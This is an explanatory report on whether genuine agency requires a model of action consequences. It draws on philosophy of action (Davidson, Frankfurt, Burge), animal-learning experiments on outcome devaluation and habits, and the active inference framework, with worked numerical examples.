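# Whether genuine agency requires a model of action consequences

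## What separates acting from merely behaving

Agency is the capacity to act, and an agent is anything that has it. Nearly everyone agrees that adult humans are agents and that falling rocks are not. People disagree about dogs, bacteria, thermostats and computer programs because they disagree about what acting requires. One proposal, which this report calls *the requirement*, is that a system acts only if a *consequence model* guides its behaviour. A consequence model is anything in the system that encodes how outcomes depend on what the system does. Opponents of the requirement think something else turns behaviour into action, such as the fact that a living thing keeps itself alive by what it does.

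A woman reaches for the handlebar of her bicycle. The next day a gust of wind throws her sideways and her hand lands on the same handlebar. Her arm might follow much the same path both times, but she did the reaching, whereas the lurch happened to her. A theory of action has to explain this difference. Coughs, sneezes and blinks lie somewhere in between. Someone who coughs has in a minimal sense done something, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action points out, but has usually been passive throughout. A cough is behaviour because the body produces it, but it is not an action in the sense used here, which is something a system does rather than something that happens in or to it.

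### Davidson on intention and reasons

In the most influential modern answer, Davidson (2001) proposed in *Essays on Actions and Events* that an event is a person's action if it has at least one description under which the person did it intentionally. He compared three ways of spilling coffee. A man may tip out his cup meaning to spill the coffee. He may instead tip it out believing it holds tea, in which case he spills the coffee unintentionally, but the spill is still his action because he emptied the cup intentionally. Or someone may jiggle his hand, in which case the spill is not his action. The test also counts mistakes as actions. Nobody misreads a sign on purpose, but misreading a sign involves reading it, and the reading is intentional.

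The same event can be described in many ways because each of its effects provides another description. A man moves his finger, and by doing so flicks a switch, lights a room and alerts a prowler he didn't know was there. He did all of these things. It would therefore be absurd to require an agent to foresee everything its behaviour leads to. The requirement can only be that the agent's model covers the outcome in the description under which the behaviour was intentional.

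Davidson admitted that his test explains action in terms of intention, which is no clearer. His account of intention, which he later revised, came from an earlier essay. It holds that to act intentionally is to act for a reason, and that the reason is a cause of the action. If Smith burns down his house to collect the insurance, his desire for the money is among the causes of the fire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes this structure as practical reasoning with two premises, one for the agent's goal and another for how the agent thinks it can be attained. The second premise involves a model of consequences, since Smith has to believe that a fire would bring him the money. Davidson's account requires the agent to have some belief about what the behaviour will bring about, but the belief may be false. An officer who torpedoes the *Bismarck*, thinking it is the *Tirpitz*,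 has still acted.

Davidson required much more of agents than a model of action consequences. He thought that only creatures with language have beliefs and desires. Tomczyk (2024) reconstructs his reasoning in *I Act Therefore I Live*. On this account, to think is to take an attitude, such as assertion or doubt, towards some content. This requires a grasp of truth and falsity, which only those who exchange meanings with others in speech have. By this standard, dogs and infants do not act. Requiring only a consequence model is a weaker condition, since a rat's brain or a robot's memory could in principle contain one.

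The right beliefs and desires can cause a movement that is not an action. Davidson himself gave the standard example. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands slacken. His desire and his belief about consequences caused the movement that would satisfy the desire, but he did not act. Defenders of the causal theory therefore say that the mental states must cause the movement "in the right way", and explaining what that means has been their most persistent difficulty.

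### Frankfurt's spider and Burge's primitive agency

In "The Problem of Action" (1978), Harry Frankfurt argued against the causal theorists that a movement is an action because of the agent's relation to it while it is happening, whatever came before. An action is movement under the agent's guidance. Roughly, a movement is purposive if its course would adjust to compensate for interference, and it is an action if the agent, and not merely some mechanism inside the agent, does the guiding. A person's pupils widen in a regulated way as the light fades, but the person does not guide them. An agent can also guide a movement without constantly intervening. A driver coasting downhill, satisfied with the car's speed and direction, may touch nothing for a minute and still be in control because he is ready to intervene, whereas the climber has no such control over his slackening fingers.

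Frankfurt compares a spider that moves its legs to walk with one whose legs a boy moves in the same pattern by pulling strings tied to them. In the second case, the legs move but the spider does not move them. Frankfurt thought this was the same contrast we find in people between what an agent does and what merely happens to it. If he is right, the contrast cannot depend on intentions or reasons of the kind Davidson described, because spiders presumably have none.

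The word "presumably" matters there. After presenting Frankfurt's argument, the lecture notes *Mind and Reality* ask whether we are sure that spiders lack intentions, and refer the reader to research on spider cognition. I don't think much depends on the species, though, because if spiders turned out to plan, the argument could use a simpler animal.

The species matters little, though: if spiders turned out to plan, the argument could move to a simpler animal.

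Defenders of the causal theory have also answered Frankfurt directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency* list half a dozen who argue that intentions can guide a movement, by sustaining and steering it, as well as start it. Frankfurt himself left it somewhat unclear what makes guidance the agent's own rather than the work of a part of the agent.

Tyler Burge's *Primitive agency and natural norms* (2009) counts a whole organism's coordinated behaviour as primitive agency when it comes from the organism's central capacities for behaviour and has a function for the organism. The swimming of a paramecium, a single-celled animal that moves by beating its cilia, qualifies, but its digestion does not. Burge does not require the organism to represent anything. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of his later book, *Origins of Objectivity*, describes his distinction between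 perception, which represents things as objective, and the mere sensory registration of information. A paramecium registers chemicals and obstacles without perceiving them, so on Burge's view action existed before representation. His definition is weakest in its use of "central", because a single cell has no brain and it is unclear what would make one of its capacities central and another peripheral.

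Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, concludes from this history that philosophers who start from human intentional action generally find it hard to give a positive account of anything simpler. Starting from the paramecium is also risky, because the resulting account may count so much as action that it can no longer distinguish action from mere behavior, such as a cough.

### Model, representation, goal and policy

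Four ordinary words do most of the work in the argument for the requirement, and all four have looser uses that cause trouble.

A *representation* is a state that stands for something and can be wrong about it. A weather report can be wrong about how much rain fell, but the depth of a puddle can't, even though the depth depends on the rainfall.

A *model* is a structure whose relations match those of something else, so that we can use it to work out how that thing is or would be. A tide table is a model of a harbour in this sense. A consequence model is a model that takes a situation and something the system might do, and gives an outcome or a set of outcomes with probabilities. "Do" must have a thin sense here, in which coughing is something people do, because otherwise the definition would already contain the notion of action that the requirement is meant to explain.

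A *goal* is a state of affairs that a system directs its behaviour towards, tending to change that behaviour when it stops leading there.

A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each situation. (In active inference, a theory of perception and action discussed later, the word means a candidate course of action.) "At the church, turn left" is part of a policy. It specifies what the driver should do but not where the turn leads. Someone with a map and a destination can work out such a rule and give it to a driver who has neither. Much of the dispute about the requirement is about whether that driver, or a machine in the same position, is acting for an end.

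### The main argument

The case for the requirement has three premises and a conclusion.

1. An action is behaviour done for an end.
2. To behave for an end is to do something because of what it would bring about.
3. Doing something on that ground takes a representation of what it would bring about.
4. So acting takes a consequence model.

Premise 1 separates reaching from coughing. Coughing usefully clears the throat, but this does not make clearing the throat an end for which someone coughs. Unintended actions fit the premise under Davidson's test, because although the man with the cup did not spill coffee for any end, he did empty the cup for one.

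Premise 2 explains the phrase "for an end". The important word in the premise is "would", because when the woman reaches for the handlebar, her hand is not on it yet and may never get there if the bicycle topples over.

This is the main support for premise 3. An outcome that has not happened cannot cause anything now, so if the reaching occurs because of the outcome, something already present must stand in for it. A representation is the obvious candidate, but past outcomes can also stand in for future ones. If reaching movements have ended in a grasp many times before, and the movement persists because of those successes, then in a sense it occurs because of what such movements bring about, even though nothing in the system forecasts the outcome. Whether that sense is enough for premise 2 is the argument's most vulnerable point.

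The step to the conclusion also needs care, because premise 3 requires a representation of the link between a behaviour and its outcome, not just of the goal. A simple thermostat has a setting for the temperature it keeps, but nothing in it represents the boiler's effect on the room. The engineer who designed it to switch the boiler on when the reading is low knew that this would warm the room.

The conclusion has two readings, which call for different evidence. On the *constitutive* reading, behaviour without a consequence model is not action at all, however well it turns out. Davoody Beni (2026) defends a current version in *Agency as a functional kind*, arguing that the essential property of agents, natural or artificial, is the ability to make counterfactual models of what would follow from different actions. On the *practical* reading, a system without a consequence model may act, but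 it will not act competently, at least where the world is too varied for fixed rules to work. A very successful system with no model would refute the practical reading but not the constitutive one, since a defender of the constitutive reading could reply that the system succeeds without acting. A proof that every good controller contains a model would not show that a bad controller fails to act.

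A consequence model is not sufficient on either reading. A flight simulator models how an aircraft's height and heading depend on the controls, but it has no goal and does not use its predictions to select its own behaviour. Connecting it to a real aircraft, with a destination and a procedure for picking the control movements that it predicts will lead there, would supply both. A person with an excellent model of the world still sneezes, and the model plays no part in the sneeze. Even when knowledge of the consequences produces a movement, the movement may not be an action, as the climber's case shows. This is why the requirement includes the word "guides".

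### Where the rival views leave the argument

Carl Ginet, Timothy O'Connor and E. J. Lowe are among the few philosophers who reject premise 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think an agent can start an action spontaneously, for no reason and without prior intent. In their view, the agent's power to initiate an action distinguishes it from mere behavior.

Anyone who counts habits as actions done for an end would reject premise 2. Psychologists distinguish model-based control, in which an animal or machine predicts what each option would lead to, from model-free control, in which it chooses using stored values learned from past rewards. If model-free control is enough for behaving for an end, then behaving for an end does not always depend on what the behaviour would bring about.

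Most objections are to premise 3. Frankfurt's guidance seems to require only that a movement correct itself under the agent's control, and Burge's account of primitive agency explicitly requires no representation. Enactivists, who regard cognition as a living system's activity of making sense of its surroundings, locate the end of action in the organism's self-maintenance and think the organism need not represent that end. Other critics argue from human skill that an improvising jazz musician or a driver on a familiar road responds directly to the situation, and that positing a representation for every adjustment makes an account clumsy and implausible. The usual reply is that the driver is on that road because of a plan, and the plan does represent where the road leads.

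Teleologists, who explain purpose by function, offer a subtler way to deny premise 3. Butterfill's *Two kinds of purposive action* contrasts them with Mentalists, using the case of Ashwin, who buys Sarah lilies to cheer her up. For a Mentalist, Sarah's liking lilies is Ashwin's reason because of what is in his mind. For a Teleologist such as Ruth Millikan, it is his reason because purchases of this kind have cheered people up in the past, have persisted for that reason, and worked when the recipient liked the flowers. On this account, Ashwin still has an intention and takes in information about Sarah, but he doesn't need the thought that premise 3 requires, one connecting the purchase to her cheering up, because the history of such purchases already makes that connection. Butterfill concludes that both sides are right about different cases, and that there are two kinds of purposive action.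 If so, premise 3 holds for only one of them.

Two further views keep the whole argument but interpret it differently. Daniel Dennett ascribes beliefs and goals to a system when doing so successfully predicts its behaviour. On this view, a system may satisfy premise 3 simply because observers predict it well by treating it as if it had a model. In active inference, a model of the consequences of action distinguishes planned behaviour from reactive behaviour, so one can accept the conclusion for planners while disputing whether merely reactive creatures act at all.

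## How experiments test whether an animal acts for an outcome

A rat presses a lever, gets a food pellet, and presses more and more over the following days. Perhaps it wants pellets, and something in its brain encodes that pressing brings them. Or perhaps the pellets have only strengthened a tendency to press whenever the lever is in view. Premises 2 and 3 of the main argument fit the first possibility but not the second. Nobody could tell the two apart by watching the rat while pressing still produces pellets. Since about 1980, psychologists have designed experiments in which the two kinds of rat would behave differently.

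### The belief and desire criteria

The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed a general standard in 1990, then restated and defended it in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995). They argued that explaining an animal's behaviour by mental states is justified only if experiments show that the behaviour depends on a belief that the action causes the outcome and on a desire for the outcome. The belief and desire must also combine rationally, so that the animal does what would satisfy the desire if the belief were true. Such a belief is a consequence model that covers only one action and one outcome. Unlike Davidson's account, this standard does not require language.

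Experimenters can test for each criterion. They test for the desire by changing how much the animal wants the food, and for the belief by changing whether pressing the lever affects the animal's chances of getting it.

### Outcome devaluation

Adams and Dickinson reported the first successful outcome devaluation experiment in 1981. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes it. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenters then paired eating the pellets with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, and over several pairings the rats ate fewer pellets. A comparison group experienced the pellets and the illness at separate times. Finally, both groups could press the lever again but received no pellets, a procedure called an extinction test. The rats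 whose pellets had been paired with illness pressed less than the comparison group.

Withholding the pellets in the last step is essential because otherwise a rat could have learned during that step that pressing now had a nasty result. Without them, it could rely only on having learned earlier that pressing brings pellets and, separately, that pellets are now disgusting. It had never pressed the lever and received a disgusting pellet, so to press less it had to combine these two pieces of knowledge.

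This result addresses the weak point in premise 3, that past outcomes might substitute for future ones. The rat's past presses had produced good food, so if that history alone controlled its behaviour, it should have kept pressing. Something in the rat must have connected pressing with the pellets' current value.

### Model-based and model-free control

The difference can be put in numbers. Suppose that a press yields a pellet with probability 0.9, that a pellet is worth 1, and that getting nothing is worth 0. A model-based controller stores the probability and the pellet's worth separately and combines them when it has to choose:

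value of pressing = (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 0) = 0.9

A model-free controller stores a single number for pressing. After each press it moves that number some fraction of the way towards the reward it has just received:

new value = old value + fraction × (reward − old value)

With enough practice and a small fraction, the number settles close to 0.9. Both controllers therefore press, since doing nothing is worth 0.

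Now the pellets become aversive while the lever is out of reach, and their worth drops to −1. The model-based controller computes 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9 and stops pressing. The model-free controller hasn't pressed the lever since the change, so its value for pressing is still 0.9 and it keeps pressing.

The same arithmetic explains why the experimenter turns the dispenser off. Let the fraction be 0.1. If spoiled pellets arrived during the test, the stored number would on average fall below zero by the seventh press, and soon the two controllers would look alike. With no pellets each press earns 0, so the number shrinks towards zero without dropping below it. (Whether a successful agent of the model-free type must nevertheless contain a model somewhere is a mathematical question that a later section takes up.)

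### Tasting the food again

In later experiments by Balleine and Dickinson, thirsty rats pressed a lever for sucrose in a single session and then became ill once. Only the rats that tasted the sucrose again before the test pressed less. Balleine and colleagues favour an explanation called *incentive learning*, in which the illness changes how the sucrose will taste, but the rat must taste it again to learn that it no longer likes it.

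A rat that keeps pressing has therefore not necessarily failed the test, because it may still want something that it would dislike if it got it. Heyes and Dickinson gave a similar example. An experimenter might make rats thirsty instead of hungry, expecting this to change how hard they work for sucrose solution. If their behaviour stayed the same, the experimenter might wrongly conclude that no desire was involved. The switch changes their behaviour only if they have previously consumed the solution and food pellets while thirsty.

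The best evidence of purpose here comes from the rats that tasted the sucrose again and then pressed less with none on offer, because drinking sucrose does not change the value a model-free controller stores for pressing. The rat's initial persistence is weaker evidence, since a model-free controller with a stored value of 0.9 would also begin by pressing hard. Butterfill does take this persistence as positive evidence of purpose, arguing that the rat presses because it still wants sugar and gives up when it encounters the sugar and finds it repellent, whereas on a simple associative theory the aversion should have kept its pressing low from the start.

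Robert Rescorla, however, found that a single pairing with illness reduced responding even without a second taste. Balleine and colleagues suspected that whether rats needed the second taste depended on how close the action was to the food. They trained sixteen thirsty rats to press a lever and then pull a chain, or the reverse. After one session with sucrose as the reward, eight rats received lithium chloride immediately. The other eight received it six hours later, a delay that had not made sucrose less attractive in earlier work. In the next day's extinction test, the first group performed the second action less than the delayed group did, but the first action just as often. In a further experiment, all the rats became ill straight after training, and half then tasted sucrose again. Tasting it again reduced the first action but did not affect the second.

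Their explanation is that a Pavlovian process influences actions close to the food. Cues that have accompanied a reward can attract or repel an animal even if it does not estimate what its behaviour will achieve. If so, a rat may respond less after devaluation without using a model of consequences. Much better evidence for premise 3 comes from an action one step removed from the food, which declines only once the rat has discovered that it now dislikes the food. The groups were small, but an earlier experiment that used satiety instead of illness gave the same pattern.

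### Contingency degradation

The second test keeps the food the same but breaks its connection with the action. This is difficult because an animal that presses faster also changes how often rewards and presses coincide. Hammond (1980), in *The effect of contingency upon the appetitive conditioning of free-operant behavior*, solved the problem by dividing time into seconds. He set one probability of reward for seconds in which the rat pressed and another for seconds in which it didn't, and trained fifty-seven rats to press for water under different combinations of these probabilities.

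The contingency is the probability of the outcome when the animal acts minus its probability when the animal does not. For example, a lever press might bring water with probability 0.05 in any given second, while water never comes in a second without a press. If the experimenter then delivers water with probability 0.05 in the seconds without a press too, the contingency falls to zero. Water still follows a press as often as before, but pressing no longer makes it more likely. According to *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, animals usually perform the action less when given such free rewards.

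Free rewards might make an animal less hungry or thirsty, so a well-designed experiment has to rule that out. In *Controlling one's world*, marmosets learned two actions, each of which earned a different juice. The experimenters then gave them one of the juices for free. The animals reduced an action more when the free juice was the one that action earned than when it was the other juice. General satisfaction with juice would not explain this difference.

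Degradation is weaker evidence of a consequence model than devaluation, because the animal experiences the new arrangement before the test. If pellets arrive with probability 0.9 whether or not the rat presses, a model-based controller values pressing and not pressing equally. But a model-free controller that stores a value for each option will learn the same two values after enough trials.

Experimenters can also ask human participants what they think their actions do. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* describes a task in which participants could press a space bar for 25-pence rewards during two-minute blocks. After each block, they judged how far their pressing had caused the rewards. According to the title, this knowledge did not match behaviour in obsessive-compulsive disorder. A correct belief about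 the effect of pressing would not meet the requirement if it had no influence on the pressing.

### Ideomotor theory

An animal could meet the belief and desire criteria through associations alone, and these might run from outcome to action or from action to outcome. According to ideomotor theory, which William James made famous, a movement becomes linked with the idea of its result, so thinking of the result later triggers the movement. On this account, thinking of a pellet makes the rat press the lever. Alternatively, the rat might consider pressing, which brings pellets to mind, and then press if they seem worth having.

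Only the second arrangement is a consequence model, because an ideomotor link leads from an outcome to an action rather than from an action to its outcome. This is a problem for premise 3, because a creature with only ideomotor links would represent its end and move because of that representation, without ever predicting what the movement would bring about.

The animal might also mistakenly press the lever when it no longer wanted pellets, because the sight of the lever reminded it of them. De Wit and Dickinson (2009), in *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour*, argue that ideomotor links explain priming, in which a reminder of an outcome prompts the action that used to obtain it. They give links from action to outcome the main role in choices that depend on current needs, and they combine both kinds of link in one model. If they are right, premise 3 holds for the behaviour that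 devaluation is meant to detect, though some behaviour that begins with the thought of an outcome involves no prediction of what the action will bring about.

### Allen and Bekoff's objections

The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff doubted that experiments of this kind could settle whether an animal's behaviour was intentional. They pointed out that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, since one can always save the hypothesis by changing a background assumption. They also thought the criteria took too little account of an animal's evolutionary history and natural surroundings.

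Heyes and Dickinson accepted the first point and said they had never claimed to offer a decisive test. But they insisted that something had to count against explanations by belief and desire, because otherwise people would extend such explanations to sunflowers turning towards the light.

The sharpest exchange was about omission schedules, in which approaching or pecking at something prevents food from arriving. Many animals keep approaching anyway, which looks irrational. Allen and Bekoff replied that chicks that still reached their food bowl 30 per cent of the time might reasonably go on believing that approach brought food. Heyes and Dickinson answered with the case of a pigeon that had learned that a small visual stimulus signalled food, and pecked at it. Under the omission schedule each peck cancelled the food, so the stimulus stopped signalling food and the bird gradually stopped pecking.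 Food then returned, the stimulus became a signal again, and the bird resumed pecking, completing two full cycles in forty trials. Occasional rewards for pecking could not have sustained a belief that pecking brought food, because the food that revived the pecking came when the bird was not pecking.

The reply succeeds against the proposal it addresses, because it shows that a belief about the effect of pecking did not control this pecking. It leaves open whether beliefs control other pigeon behavior.

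Allen and Bekoff also objected that mental states might influence an animal's behaviour without the animal reasoning about means and ends. A bee might have a map of its surroundings even if its behaviour failed the tests. Heyes and Dickinson asked how anyone would recognise such a state. Well-adapted behaviour does not prove that it exists, because natural selection can make an unthinking response look rational in the conditions in which it evolved. Experimenters therefore have to test the animal in conditions where the usual connections between actions and outcomes no longer hold.

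Allen (2001), in *Intentionality*, objects to fixing a definition before the comparative work is done. Chemists who had defined gold by its colour and hardness before they understood atoms would have prejudged what gold was. In one of his examples, low-ranking male vervet monkeys treated an infant more gently when they could see its mother behind clear glass than when she was behind a metal sheet or a one-way mirror. Mothers who had watched through the mirror later retaliated against the males, and after a few such experiences the males spent more time inspecting the mirror than interacting with the infant. Allen calls this evidence anecdotal, but it fits Heyes and Dickinson's advice because evolution could not have prepared the monkeys for a one-way mirror. His point about definitions still limits what a failed test can show. Passing a careful devaluation test is good evidence that an animal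 has a consequence model, but an animal that fails may have a model that the experimenter did not manage to engage.

### The problem of habits

The amount of practice an animal has had can change the result of the test. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* recounts Adams's discovery that moderately trained rats press less after devaluation while heavily trained rats keep pressing, a finding repeated in a long series of experiments. The simulated agent in that paper trades the accuracy of goal-directed control against the speed of habit.

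The amount of practice does not reliably predict whether an animal will be sensitive to outcome devaluation. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats had 2, 8, 16 or 31 training sessions, and devaluation reduced pressing only in those that had 16. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* describes rats that were sensitive after one session but soon became insensitive when the insertion of the lever signaled each trial. The rats in *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, which pressed for alcohol, were still sensitive as a group after at least 100 sessions. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts to induce habits in people.

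A response that persists after its outcome has lost its value fails Heyes and Dickinson's standard, whatever produces it. This is awkward because people type and brake out of habit, and typing and braking seem to be things they do. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* treats habits and goal-directed actions as two kinds of voluntary behaviour. But when the lorry in front slows down, a passenger may stamp on the floor of the car even though he knows there is no pedal under his foot, and his stamp seems closer to a sneeze than to an action. If the driver brakes at the same moment, perhaps from the same habit, it would be strange to deny that she acted.

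A defender of the constitutive reading could still say that habits are mere behaviour. This is easier to accept if the habitual movement is part of a larger activity. A typist does not choose each keystroke for its consequences, but she stops typing when she learns that nobody needs the letter. The typing as a whole passes the devaluation test even if the keystrokes don't. Similarly, the driver's braking is part of a journey that she is guiding and could abandon.

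Another option is to say that a habit keeps the purpose for which the behaviour was first learned. The driver learned to brake in order to stop the car, so her braking is still for the sake of stopping. This requires the behaviour to have been goal-directed at an earlier stage, and the rats that failed the test after only two or eight sessions had shown no such stage. It also implies, oddly, that someone who sets out for a shop on Saturday and absent-mindedly drives to the office is driving there to get to work, even though he doesn't want to go to work that day.

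The criteria might instead pick out one kind of purposive action among others. Butterfill's argument has this form, but his division does not rescue habits. His two kinds are actions done in awareness of one's reasons and unreflective actions that nonetheless serve a purpose, such as running for a bus without thinking about why running might help. He counts the lever-pressing rat as an example of the second kind and puts learned responses to stimuli outside both. To bring habits in, one would have to follow Millikan, who, as Butterfill reads her, draws no firm line between purposive behaviour and behaviour with a biological function. Coughing has a biological function too, so her approach gives up the contrast that premise 1 was supposed to explain. (Enactivists defend the agency of habits on other grounds, which a later section considers.)

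Treating a habitual movement as part of a larger action has the fewest drawbacks, because it counts typing and braking as agency without counting every useful reflex. It also predicts that people will generally abandon a practised movement once the whole activity loses its point. The five failures to induce habits fit that prediction but support it only weakly, because some of those experiments told participants that a reward had lost its value. The paper suggests that such an instruction may favour goal-directed thinking and so hide the effect of practice.

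## How active inference models the consequences of action

The devaluation experiments suggest that a rat can combine what it has learned about a lever with how much it currently wants pellets. Active inference, a mathematical theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators, offers an explanation of how a brain might do this. In the theory, perceiving, acting and planning all reduce a quantity called free energy. The theory is relevant to whether genuine agency requires a model of action consequences because its equations distinguish choices that depend on predicting each action's consequences from behaviour that involves no such prediction.

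### The Markov blanket

Active inference rests on the *free energy principle*, which applies to far more than brains. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) begin by asking what a thing must do if it exists, meaning that it stays distinct from its surroundings for some time. For any such thing, they divide the world into four sets of states. In the case of a single cell, the internal states are those of its interior, the sensory states are those of its surface, the active states are those of the protein filaments under the surface that move it, and the external states are those of everything else.

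External and internal states affect each other only through the sensory and active states, which together form the *Markov blanket*. The blanket's defining statistical property is that, for someone who already knows its state, learning about the external states gives no further information about the internal ones.

The inside and the outside still vary together because the blanket connects them. For each state of the blanket, there is a most likely internal state and a probability distribution over external states. A theorist can pair the two and treat the internal state as encoding an estimate of the surroundings, so the cell looks as if it were inferring what is outside. Friston and his co-authors use the words "as if" themselves, and critics object that the model may belong only to the observer.

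The division into four is an idealisation. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) concedes that the boundary is not strictly a Markov blanket in some of the more interesting cases. An experiment could refute a specific model of a specific organism, but not the principle itself. Friston and colleagues compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which doesn't tell anyone how to throw a ball but lets a physicist calculate the path of a particular ball. Since the principle applies to many things that nobody considers agents, having a Markov blanket cannot be what makes something an agent.

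### The generative model

Active inference represents the consequences of action in a *generative model*, a probability model of how hidden states of the world, and the actions that change them, produce sensations. *Active inference as a theory of sentient behavior* (Pezzulo, Parr and Friston, 2024) illustrates this with a memory task. A person looks at a cross on a screen while a target appears near the edge and vanishes. After a delay, a signal prompts the person to look where the target was. The hidden states are the direction of the person's gaze, the location of the target and the stage of the task.

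The model's *likelihood* gives the probability of each sensation for each combination of hidden states. For example, it specifies what the person would see when looking at the centre while the target is at the top left. The *transitions* describe how the hidden states change. The person's eye movements change the direction of gaze, but the target stays in place and the task moves through its stages whatever the person does. The model also contains *preferences* over sensations, and here the person prefers the signal for a correct response.

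The consequence model consists of the likelihood and the transitions that depend on action. Given an eye movement, the transitions predict the new direction of gaze, and the likelihood predicts what the person will then see. A generative model whose transitions did not depend on action would not be a consequence model, though it could still predict a great deal, as a weather forecast does.

Active inference expresses preferences as probabilities, so an animal that prefers warmth has a model in which warmth is likely. This seems to confuse wanting with expecting. Pezzulo and his co-authors defend the approach by pointing out that living things survive only within a limited range of states. A fish, for example, is rarely out of water and would not live long if it often were. Treating preferred outcomes as likely ones is less natural for someone who hopes to win a lottery. In planning, however,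 the theory uses one distribution for the outcomes an animal prefers and another for the outcomes it predicts from a given action, so it can describe an animal that wants warmth but predicts cold.

### Variational free energy and reflexes

Let *o* be the current sensation and *s* the hidden state that caused it. Q(s) is the set of probabilities the system currently assigns to the possible hidden states, and P stands for probabilities under its generative model. The variational free energy is

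F = D[Q(s) ‖ P(s | o)] − ln P(o)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. It is never negative, and it is zero when the two match. A "belief" in this theory is a probability distribution, so D here measures how far the system's beliefs are from the ones it should have, given the sensation. The last term, −ln P(o), is the *surprise* of the sensation, which is larger the less probable the sensation is under the model.

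A system can therefore lower F by improving its beliefs, which is perception, or by changing its sensations, which is action. Suppose an animal's model gives warmth a probability of 0.9 and cold a probability of 0.1, and the animal feels cold. The surprise is −ln 0.1, or 2.30. Even if the animal worked out exactly why it was cold, F would not fall below 2.30. If it did something that made it feel warm, the surprise would fall to −ln 0.9, or 0.11.

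A reflex can reduce the error between a current sensation and a setting, just as a thermostat can by turning on a boiler. Active inference explains bodily movement similarly. The brain predicts how a limb will feel, instead of sending it commands, and reflexes move the limb until it feels that way. The reflexes don't need to estimate what would happen if they did nothing, because their wiring already connects each error with a response that reduces it.

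Free energy (F) scores only sensations the system already has. An animal resting in a warm place that will soon turn cold has low free energy, so F gives it no reason to leave. To compare leaving with staying, the animal has to score sensations it hasn't had yet, including those that would follow from the option it rejects.

### Expected free energy

Since future sensations are unknown, the theory averages over the ones the model predicts for each *policy*, or candidate course of action. The result is the *expected free energy* of the policy *u*:

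G(u) = risk + ambiguity

Risk is the divergence D[Q(o | u) ‖ P(o)] between the outcomes predicted for the policy and the preferred outcomes. Ambiguity is the uncertainty about sensations that would remain even if the system knew the hidden state, averaged over the states the policy might lead to. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues, 2024) illustrates ambiguity with a person who has lost their keys at night and searches first under a street lamp, where looking will settle whether the keys are there. When a system is still learning its model, the full equation also favours policies that would teach the system more, which makes it explore.

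Policies with a lower G are more probable. The rule is P(u) = softmax(−G), which means

P(u) = e^(−G(u)) ÷ (the sum of e^(−G) over all the policies)

Suppose the small animal can move to another patch of ground or stay where it is. Each patch is either warm or cold, and the animal always senses which correctly, so there is no ambiguity. Its preferences assign probability 0.9 to warmth and 0.1 to cold. Under its model, the probability of warmth is 0.8 if it moves and 0.3 if it stays.

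risk of moving = 0.8 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.1) = 0.04

risk of staying = 0.3 × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.9) + 0.7 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.1) = 1.03

The animal moves with a probability of about 0.73. Swapping the two predictions, so that moving gives warmth with probability 0.3 and staying gives it with probability 0.8, makes the animal stay with a probability of about 0.73. The choice reverses only because the predicted consequences have changed, since the animal has the same preferences, feels the same temperature and can make the same movements.

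Suppose instead that the original predictions hold, but the animal has a fever and now prefers cold with probability 0.9. The risk of moving becomes 1.36 and the risk of staying becomes 0.15, so the animal stays with probability 0.77. Its choice changes without further experience of either patch, as it does in an animal that passes a devaluation test.

Risk can increase as the preferred outcome becomes more likely, because a preference of 0.9 for warmth means that the ideal is to be warm nine times out of ten. With the original preferences, a third patch that was certain to be warm would have a risk of 0.11, higher than the 0.04 for moving to a patch that is probably warm. If the preference for warmth were 0.999, the certain patch would have a risk of 0.001 and the probable one 0.88, so a very strong preference works much like an ordinary goal.

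Options with the same risk can differ in ambiguity, and therefore in G. Suppose gusts of wind on another patch make the animal feel warm 80 per cent of the time and cold 20 per cent of the time, whatever the state of the ground. The risk is 0.04 again, but the ambiguity is 0.50, so G is 0.54. On the earlier patch with the same chance of warmth, the animal could learn about the ground from what it feels, and it chooses that patch over this one with a probability of 0.62.

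### Reactive, sentient and intentional behaviour

Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023), in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, use this formalism to classify behaviour. They draw a "bright line" between actions based on a generative model that includes the consequences of action and actions based on one that does not. *Reactive* behaviour, such as a reflex or a thermostat's maintenance of a set point, relies on a model without these consequences. *Sentient* behaviour relies on a model that includes them, and the system plans by comparing the sensory consequences of its options, using the rule P(u) = softmax(−G). They suggest that insects might behave in this second way.

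They call behaviour *intentional* when the system also works back from a goal state. Suppose someone in a cellar intends to reach the roof. The cellar has doors to the hall and to a coal store. The hall leads to the landing, the landing to the attic, and the attic to the roof. The procedure starts at the roof and finds every place from which the roof is one move away, then two moves, and so on until it reaches the cellar, which is four moves away. The next move must therefore lead to a place within three moves of the roof. The hall qualifies and the coal store does not, so the procedure adds a heavy penalty, H, to any policy that leads to the coal store. The rule becomes P(u) = softmax(−G − H). In simulations of Pong and the Tower of Hanoi, agents with this term solved harder versions that agents without it could not solve.

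Friston and his co-authors use "intentional" in a narrow sense. They say that a baby could not act intentionally by their definition, because it has no precise model of hidden states. Davidson's sense required a reason, which can be as simple as wanting a drink and believing there is water in the glass. The animal that moves because it predicts warmth already has a goal, a representation of how its behaviour is linked to that goal, and a choice that depends on both, so it meets the requirement without H. The relevant distinction for the requirement is therefore between reactive and sentient behaviour.

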